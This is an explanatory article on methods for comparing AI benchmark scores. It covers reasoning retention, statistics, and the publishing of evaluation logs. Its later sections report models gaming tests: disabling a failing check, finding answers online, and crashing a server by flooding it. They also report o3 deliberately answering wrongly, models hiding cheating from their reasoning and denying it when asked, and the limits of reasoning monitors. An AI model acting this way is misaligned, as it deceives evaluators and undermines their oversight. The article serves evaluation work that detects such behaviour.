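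Comparable scores can also be too close to show a difference between models. On the same benchmark, GPT-6.2 scored 95.8% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 93.8%. The conditions match just as well, but 2 points on a set of 120 puzzles is a difference of two or three puzzles, so the models are effectively tied.

### Why evaluators get different scores

Independent evaluators test several companies' models themselves, which removes one source of differences between scores, but their results can still differ from the companies' and from one another's. Epoch AI ran the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet 16 times on GPQA Diamond and got an average of 55%, plus or minus 3 points, while Anthropic had reported 65%. Epoch AI attributes the gap to differences in settings, but notes that testers often don't publish their prompt or temperature (a setting for how random the model's choices are), which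 makes the exact cause hard to find.

In a later analysis, Epoch AI traces disagreements between scores to how the tester sets up the benchmark and how the tester accesses the model. Even GPQA Diamond, a simple list of multiple-choice questions, has no agreed set-up. Four widely used programs for running it give the model different instructions, and their default temperatures range from 0 to 1. These differences matter less than they used to. Developers' scores on the benchmark now match independent ones, and Epoch AI finds that the prompt usually has a small effect on modern reasoning models.

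Scores on agent benchmarks can differ for more reasons. Besides the harness, a tester has to supply a computing environment for the agent to work in, and a fault in it can make a task impossible or let the agent cheat. An agent with web access may find the answers online. Some benchmarks use another language model to play a customer, and replacing that model can change the score.

For open-weight models, Epoch AI found the largest differences between hosts. Some hosts returned empty answers or rate-limit errors, and a few answers ran past a ten-minute limit. In this experiment, Epoch AI retried a failed question up to three times and then marked it wrong. For its public benchmarking page, it normally resolves all such errors before publishing a score. Scores from the experiment and the public page therefore follow different rules for unfinished tasks, even though Epoch AI produced both.

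Hosts also handled the newer GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3. A score from a model's first week may therefore be too low, which is one reason to check its date.

### What evaluators disclose about reasoning

ARC Prize and Epoch AI both publish a good deal about their tests, but they leave different gaps:

| Setting | ARC Prize | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | Names the level, and undertakes to explain any it leaves out | No general rule in its account of methods |
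| Token cap | In public configuration files | No general rule in its account of methods |
| Retention | Two named harnesses for ARC-AGI-3, without labels in the *Results* list | Names the interface for OpenAI's models |
| Runs | One | Usually 16 on GPQA Diamond |
| Margin of error | None in the GPT-6 Astra table | One standard error |
| Records | Replays of ARC-AGI-3 games | Full exchanges and token counts for most of its own benchmarks |

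ARC Prize explains more clearly than Epoch AI what a model could carry over between calls, but less clearly how chance affects scores. Epoch AI's records can partly make up for its missing rules on reasoning. They include token counts, so a reader can check whether the input grew enough between two calls to contain the earlier reasoning. For FrontierMath, though, Epoch AI shows the records for only ten public questions.

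Artificial Analysis combines several benchmarks into a single Intelligence Index, and the total can hide changes in the individual scores. The Next Web reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 61 on the index, the same as the model it replaced. Its hallucination rate on one benchmark had fallen from 92% to 51%, but its results on long documents and scientific programming had got worse. Similarly, lost reasoning could lower the scores on an index's agent tasks without affecting those on single-call tasks, and a reader would see only a slightly lower total. Individual benchmark scores are therefore more useful than the total for checking reasoning settings.

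Artificial Analysis names some of the settings that affect scores. It reported that Astra scored 67 on its separate Coding Agent Index using the Codex harness. Its 2025 comparison of hosts for gpt-oss-120b specified "high" effort and 32 runs. It has since rebuilt the Intelligence Index with harder tasks as version 4.2, so scores from that version aren't comparable with Astra's 61 from an earlier version.

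A short label can cover much of the checklist. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) also gives results for APEX-Agents, the company's agent benchmark. It lists Gemini 3.5 Flash as "(High) 49.6% ± 3.9%" and Claude Fable 5 as "(Max) 45.0% ± 4.1%". The same line gives the number of attempts (one), the harness (ReAct, in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting) and the date of the last update. Given the margins of error, the 4.6-point gap is too small to rank the two models with confidence.

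The label doesn't show whether reasoning was retained between steps, which could matter a good deal on this benchmark. Mercor reports that Gemini averaged 59.4 steps per task and Fable 22.6. If the harness discarded reasoning after each step, Gemini would have worked without its earlier reasoning on more than twice as many steps as Fable. Adding two words to the label, "reasoning retained" or "reasoning discarded", would tell readers which setting was used.

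## Running a controlled comparison

When published scores can't answer a question, a tester can rerun the models and vary the settings separately. OpenAI changed retained reasoning and compaction together in its ARC-AGI-3 experiment, so its results can't show how much of the gain came from each. In a controlled comparison, the tester runs every model on the same tasks with every combination of the two settings.

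Before the first run, the tester should write down the size of difference that would matter, the rules for counting failures, and the question, which determines what to hold equal. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which tests whether a model's behaviour has changed, also fixes "equivalence bounds" in advance, which mark the range in which a difference is too small to matter. To conclude that retaining reasoning makes no practical difference, a tester would have to show that the whole margin of error around the measured difference falls inside that range. A statistically insignificant result isn't enough, because a small experiment can easily miss a large effect.

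The next step is to pin the exact version of each model, along with its host, effort level and token cap. Even then, another model may do some of the work. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long agent tasks, and that the run switched to Claude Opus 4.8 partway through. The switch appeared in a separate log event, so a harness that saved only the responses would have credited Fable with Opus's work. The evaluators compared Fable with other models on tasks it answered alone and on tasks where Opus contributed. Neither comparison measures Fable on the full benchmark, because the first leaves out the tasks it refused and the second measures two models at once.

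The tester should also run the conditions in a shuffled order. If all the runs with retained reasoning took place one week and all the runs without it the next, any change the provider made in between would look like an effect of retention.

### Four conditions for each model

Reasoning can be retained (R) or discarded (D), and a long history can go through compaction (C) or truncation (T), which gives four conditions. If $S_{RC}$ is a model's score with retained reasoning and compaction, and so on, then retention changes the score by $S_{RC} - S_{DC}$ with compaction and by $S_{RT} - S_{DT}$ with truncation. The interaction is the difference between these two effects:

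$$(S_{RC} - S_{DC}) - (S_{RT} - S_{DT})$$

If the interaction is close to zero, the tester can report a single figure for retention. A positive interaction means retention helps more when compaction is on.

Akimitsu used this kind of design for the economics problems, varying whether the prompt included an irrelevant passage and whether it asked for an explanation. The irrelevant passage lowered accuracy by about 12 points. The interaction between the two factors was −1.4 points, with a standard error of 1.3, so asking for an explanation did not detectably protect the models from the passage.

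Compaction and truncation should start at the same length, measured in the same unit. If no task reaches that length, neither takes effect and the tester needs only two conditions. To isolate the effect of retention, the harness should also generate its own summaries, using the same prompt for every model. A provider's compaction may also summarise the hidden reasoning, which would restore some of what the tester meant to discard.

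Discarding reasoning in the same way for every provider is harder. A harness can usually leave the reasoning out when it sends the history back, but Gemini 3 returns an error unless the harness adds a placeholder. The placeholder itself hurts performance, so the measured loss from discarding Gemini's reasoning could be too large. Checking token counts on a few runs can confirm that each model had its earlier reasoning in the retained conditions and not in the others.

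Every model should attempt the same tasks in every condition. Each attempt should start in a new conversation so that reasoning retained from one attempt can't help with the next.

### Repeated runs and unfinished tasks

One run per task is rarely enough to measure a small effect. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified with three models and two harnesses. A model's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they selected, with no change in settings. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a power analysis of such runs, in which detecting a 2-point gain takes about 9 runs and a 1-point gain about 36. Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many runs because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs.

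Repeated runs can't remove all the uncertainty. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates the randomness in a model's answers from the randomness in which questions the benchmark contains, and more runs reduce only the first. That is enough for someone who cares about these 200 tasks in particular, but a claim about software repair in general also depends on how well the tasks represent it.

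Miller (2024) calculates in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that if the questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, answering each one twice instead of once cuts the variance of the score by a third. Four answers cut it by half, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds. Miller also warns against lowering the temperature to make the answers less random, because this changes the model's behaviour and can make the estimate worse.

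The tester should average the repeats for each task before calculating a standard error. Treating five attempts at 200 tasks as 1,000 independent results makes the error look too small. Related tasks cause the same problem. When Miller grouped the questions in DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the standard error was three times as large as when each question counted as independent.

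Even testing two models under four conditions on 200 tasks, with five repeats of each, requires 8,000 runs. The AI Security Institute's optstop tool keeps running where uncertainty is high and stops once an estimate is precise or stable enough. The stopping rule has to be part of the plan, because a tester who stops as soon as the preferred model is ahead will exaggerate its lead.

**Failures and time-outs.** A run can end without an answer because the host failed or because the model used up its time or tokens. The tester should rerun tasks after host failures but count the model's time-outs as failures, and report how many of each occurred in every condition. Epoch AI describes rare "doom loops", in which a model repeats part of its response until it reaches the token limit. These also count as the model's failures unless the host causes them.

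Leaving unfinished runs unscored did little harm in Akimitsu's experiment because they were spread evenly across the conditions. That is unlikely in a comparison of retained and discarded reasoning, because agents that lose their reasoning often take more steps and reach the time limit more often. Excluding their time-outs would understate how much discarding reasoning hurts performance.

### A worked example

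The following figures are invented. Two models each attempt 200 tasks twice, once with their reasoning retained and once with it discarded, and everything else stays the same.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Solved in both conditions | 90 | 100 |
| Solved only with reasoning retained | 34 | 16 |
| Solved only with reasoning discarded | 10 | 10 |
| Solved in neither | 66 | 74 |
| Score with reasoning retained | 62% | 58% |
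| Score with reasoning discarded | 50% | 55% |

With its reasoning retained, A gains 34 tasks and loses 10, so its score rises by 24 tasks out of 200, or 12 percentage points. B gains 16 and loses 10, so its score rises by 3 points.

Since each model attempted the same tasks twice, the tester can calculate the error from the change on each task. Count a gained task as +1, a lost task as −1 and any other as 0. With *g* gains and *l* losses among *n* tasks, the standard error of the average change is approximately

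$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{g+l}{n} - \left(\frac{g-l}{n}\right)^2\right]}$$

For A, this gives

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.22 - 0.12^2}{200}} \approx 0.032$$

and for B

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.13 - 0.03^2}{200}} \approx 0.025$$

or 3.2 and 2.5 points. If the tester had only the total scores, A's standard error would be 4.9 points. Pairing the results reduces it because the 156 tasks that A solved in both conditions or neither add nothing to the number of changes.

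The 95% intervals, which extend 1.96 standard errors each way, run from about 6 to 18 points for A and from −2 to 8 for B. Retention clearly helped A. It may have helped B by several points or not at all, so the tester can't report that it makes no difference to B.

The effect of retention is 9 points larger for A than for B. If the two models' changes are unrelated, the standard error of this difference is

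$$\sqrt{3.2^2 + 2.5^2} \approx 4.1$$

points, and the 95% interval runs from about 1 to 17. This is fairly good evidence that retention helps A more, but it says little about how much more.

The assumption that the changes are unrelated may be wrong, because both models attempted the same tasks. The standard error is below 4.1 if retention tends to help them on the same tasks, and above 4.1 if it tends to help them on different ones. At a correlation of −0.3 it would be about 4.7, and the interval would just include zero. A tester with the results for each task can avoid the assumption by subtracting B's change from A's on every task and calculating the standard error of those differences.

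A leads by 4 points when reasoning is retained, but B leads by 5 when it is discarded, a 9-point change in the gap between them. This may be because A keeps its plan in its reasoning, while B writes more of its plan in visible messages, which are kept in both conditions.

Neither lead is strong evidence by itself. In each condition, the standard error of the gap between the models is about 5 points if their results are uncorrelated. If the correlation were 0.5, the standard error would be about 3.5 points, which is still too large to establish which model is ahead.

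The tester can report that retaining the reasoning raised A's score by 12 points, that it probably helped A more than B, and that which model scored higher depended on the condition. "Model A is better" would not be a fair report, even with "when its reasoning is retained" added. Averaging the two conditions gives 56% for A and 56.5% for B, which hides the main result and corresponds to a set-up that nobody uses.

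An experiment of this size would detect a true 9-point difference only about 59% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take about 325 tasks with one run each, by Miller's formula. Running each of the 200 tasks more than once would also help, but it wouldn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from which tasks were chosen.

A tester can estimate how much of the change is due to chance by running A twice with its reasoning retained. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses this kind of null test, in which the true effect is known to be zero. If 10 tasks change from failure to success between the two runs and 10 change the other way, the 10 tasks that A "lost" in the example needn't mean that retained reasoning ever hurt it.

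The same paper cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. If that applied here, the true standard error of the 9-point difference would be between 7 and 10 points, and the evidence that retention helps A more would largely disappear.

Time-outs could also change the conclusion. Suppose 8 of the 34 tasks A gained had timed out with reasoning discarded, and A solved all 8 when the tester extended the limit. The effect of retention on A would fall to 8 points and the difference between the models to 5, with a standard error of about 3.9. Both results are valid, the first for users with the original time limit and the second for users who can wait longer.

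Testing more models increases the chance of a false positive. Four models form six pairs, so comparing every pair under four conditions takes 24 comparisons. With the usual 5% threshold, about one of them would look significant even if all the models were equally good. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, corrects for all the comparisons, including those a tester might leave out of the report.

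### What to publish

The tester should publish the settings, the results for every task in every run, the number of unfinished runs, and the token counts and cost for each condition. With results for every task, other people can pair them by task across conditions and check the standard errors.

Logs can also show differences in setup that nobody thought to report. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, learned from transcripts posted by other evaluators that it had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while they ran it without. The benchmark's documentation didn't clearly state which was correct. A reader with only the scores could have mistaken the effect of internet access for a difference between models.

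A useful log records the conversation as well as what the grader received, its marking rules and its decision, as Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*. Some benchmarks already require public records. According to *DeltaSelect* (2026), the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard requires at least five public trials per task and includes comparisons of the same model run in its maker's harness and in a neutral one.

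### When transcripts changed the meaning of a score

METR estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol can handle tasks of about 11 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted cheating, which shows how much can depend on the transcripts. When METR left out the runs in which the model cheated, the estimate was 71 hours. The 95% interval was wide, from 13 to 11,400 hours, because leaving out those runs left no data for several of the longest tasks.

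The decision about cheating also affects Sol's ranking. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that an estimate of 11 hours puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. An estimate of 270 hours would presumably put it ahead of both. An automatic grader alone would have produced only the higher figure, because it would have marked the undetected cheating as correct.

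CAISI used language models to search its old transcripts for cheating, then had people confirm the cases where the cheating had succeeded. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, GPT-5 succeeded three times and o3 once by finding the answer or a walkthrough online. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 twice read a newer version of the code it was supposed to fix, and o4-mini passed five tasks with changes that satisfied the tests without properly fixing the software. In one of these, it disabled the failing check.

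Five of the 498 software tasks amount to about 1 point, too little to matter in most comparisons. But CAISI also found models bypassing the intended problem on CVE-Bench. It had only 15 tasks there, so each successful shortcut could add almost 7 points. In one case, GPT-4o was supposed to crash a server by exploiting a specific flaw, but it flooded the server with random data instead. The grader accepted the solution because the server had stopped responding.

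Transcripts can also show that a score is too low. Kirgis and colleagues examined τ-Bench Airline, where a model plays an airline's customer-service agent, and found that faulty and ambiguous tasks had nearly halved the share of tasks that leading models could solve five times out of five. They also describe a scoring bug in METR's tasks that led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Most of the evidence in CAISI's examples comes from commands, files and web requests, which the harness can record even if the provider hides the model's reasoning, so these cases don't show that a tester needs that reasoning. Hidden reasoning matters more when the same actions could have an innocent or a troubling explanation.

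### What hidden reasoning prevents a tester from checking

A correct solution looks the same whether the model worked it out or saw it during training. Readable reasoning may show that the model recognised the problem. When the reasoning is hidden or discarded, a tester can check for memorisation by changing the names and numbers, or writing new problems of the same kind, and seeing whether the score falls.

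Such a test helps but may not settle the matter. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports on Witness, a private benchmark of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Claude Opus 5's improvement over Opus 4.8 was much smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. In a game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move, but it scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this is consistent with training on similar games, though the benchmark can't show what data Anthropic used. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that the results don't rule out a broader improvement in reasoning.

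A low reasoning token count is another clue that a model may have remembered the answer, for example if it uses 200 tokens on a problem that normally takes it 10,000. It may instead have found a shorter method, so a low count justifies testing a changed version of the problem but not removing the point.

Many exploits of the grader leave traces in the model's actions. CAISI suggests adding tests the model doesn't know about, which can catch answers written only to pass the visible tests. A tester can also include a few impossible tasks, because any success on them must come from a fault or a shortcut.

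According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, monitoring a model's reasoning detects far more than monitoring only its actions and outputs. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) reports that when a model needed its reasoning to use a clue, the reasoning almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to notice that use.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports less encouraging results. Every model tested on computer security tasks attempted to cheat at least some of the time, and models often did so without mentioning it in their reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 rarely produced any reasoning for these attempts, because the model itself determines when to reason.

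These findings are compatible if reasoning reveals elaborate cheating better than simple cheating. A model may need to write out a plan to extract an answer from the grading software, but it can search for a published solution without one. Evaluators therefore need to check a model's actions even when they can read all of its reasoning.

Asking the model is not a good alternative either. When AISI asked models about their conduct, the models didn't consistently acknowledge attempts to cheat, and described those attempts as wrong less than half the time.

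A model that recognises it is being tested may behave differently than it would with a customer. Kirgis and colleagues describe a case in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that a high physics score would lead to a penalty, so "we should intentionally answer incorrectly". Without that reasoning, its wrong answers would have looked like a lack of ability.

METR could read Sol's raw reasoning and observed that the model reasoned a good deal about the evaluation environment. An outsider without that access could compare the model's behaviour on a realistic task and on one that looks like a test. But if the behaviour is the same, the model may have recognised both tasks as tests, or neither. Of the three doubts, whether the model recognised that it was being tested is the hardest to settle without the reasoning.

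### What summaries can replace

A reviewer can use a provider's summary of the reasoning to decide which steps to check. If the summary includes a reference to searching for the test files, the reviewer can check the commands from that step. But a summary with no reference to cheating is weak evidence that none took place, because it omits most of the reasoning and may misrepresent the rest.

Sometimes there is no reasoning summary. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) tested an OpenAI model on 22 human rights cases with three prompts. The summary was empty in 50%, 20% and 7% of cases, depending on the prompt, even though the model used an average of 1,700 to 3,500 reasoning tokens per case. The study therefore assessed only the model's visible answers.

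Unequal access to models' reasoning makes some providers' scores harder to trust than others'. AISI had to leave GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of its analysis of how models reason about cheating because it didn't have full access to their reasoning. It could analyse GPT-5.6 Sol because it had the raw reasoning text. Most outside testers don't have such access to any leading closed model, but they can read all of an open-weight model's reasoning.

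Unequal access to reasoning can penalise the more open provider. Suppose two models each cheat on 10 of 200 tasks, and the tester counts detected cheating as failure. If reviewers catch 9 cases in the model with readable reasoning and 5 in the model with hidden reasoning, the first model loses 2 percentage points more for the same amount of cheating. To avoid this, a tester can correct both scores using only evidence available for both models, such as commands and outputs, and report separately what reviewers found in the reasoning.

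The reviewers also need the same instructions for every model. CAISI found that its automated reviewers worked better when given the intended solution and examples of cheating. It started with reviewers that flagged too much, then had people remove the false alarms. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), a guide from AISI, CAISI and other evaluators, describes how to build and check such a reviewer.

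### Keeping the questions private

Private questions help rule out memorised answers, but testing a closed model means sending them to its provider. ARC Prize requires every provider to agree not to keep the questions or responses after processing them (zero data retention). It still calls its question set "semi-private" because it can't rule out some leakage over time.

A tester can retain a model's reasoning without having OpenAI store private questions if the harness sends back the encrypted reasoning itself. Continuing a conversation by identifier requires OpenAI to store the conversation, including the questions. A tester with private questions should therefore send back the encrypted reasoning where the provider allows it, and check that compaction doesn't require storage either.

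A provider's rules can still prevent a test. In June 2026, ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic required data retention for that model. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, ARC Prize would not expose its private questions, but promised to publish results if it could test the model without doing so.

This turned out to be a delay. The Decoder's headline about Opus 5, which ARC Prize tested in July, also ranks Fable 5 on the benchmark, so Fable seems to have had a score by then. For several weeks, buyers had no verified ARC score for a leading new model. They can't infer anything about a model's ability from a missing score in such a period, and a comparison that includes only tested models may leave out the best one.

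Epoch AI observes that a model developer's own API often gives weaker data security guarantees than other companies' hosting, so testers may avoid it for private benchmarks. But other hosts are more likely to cut off answers or lose settings. A tester can first run public questions through both hosts, and use the more private one only if the scores agree.

ARC Prize watches for leaks by comparing scores on its public and semi-private tasks. If the gap narrows over time, models may have had some exposure to the semi-private set. This comparison works poorly once models score close to 100% on both sets, because the gap disappears whether or not the questions have leaked. ARC Prize also guards against leaks by releasing a new version of the benchmark about once a year, which doesn't have this weakness.

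Questions withheld from the public still reach providers when their models are tested. Akimitsu published the design and results of the economics benchmark but withheld the 60 problems, which researchers can get only if they agree not to train models on them. The experiment still sent every problem through OpenRouter to the companies that host the models. NIST has started a programme that tests models on blind data. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* says it will begin with models that handle images as well as text.

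Publishing full logs would also reveal the questions. CAISI suggests releasing transcripts for a representative subset and keeping the rest private. The tester can still publish the result, token count and cost for each private task under a code number, so others can recalculate the paired standard errors.
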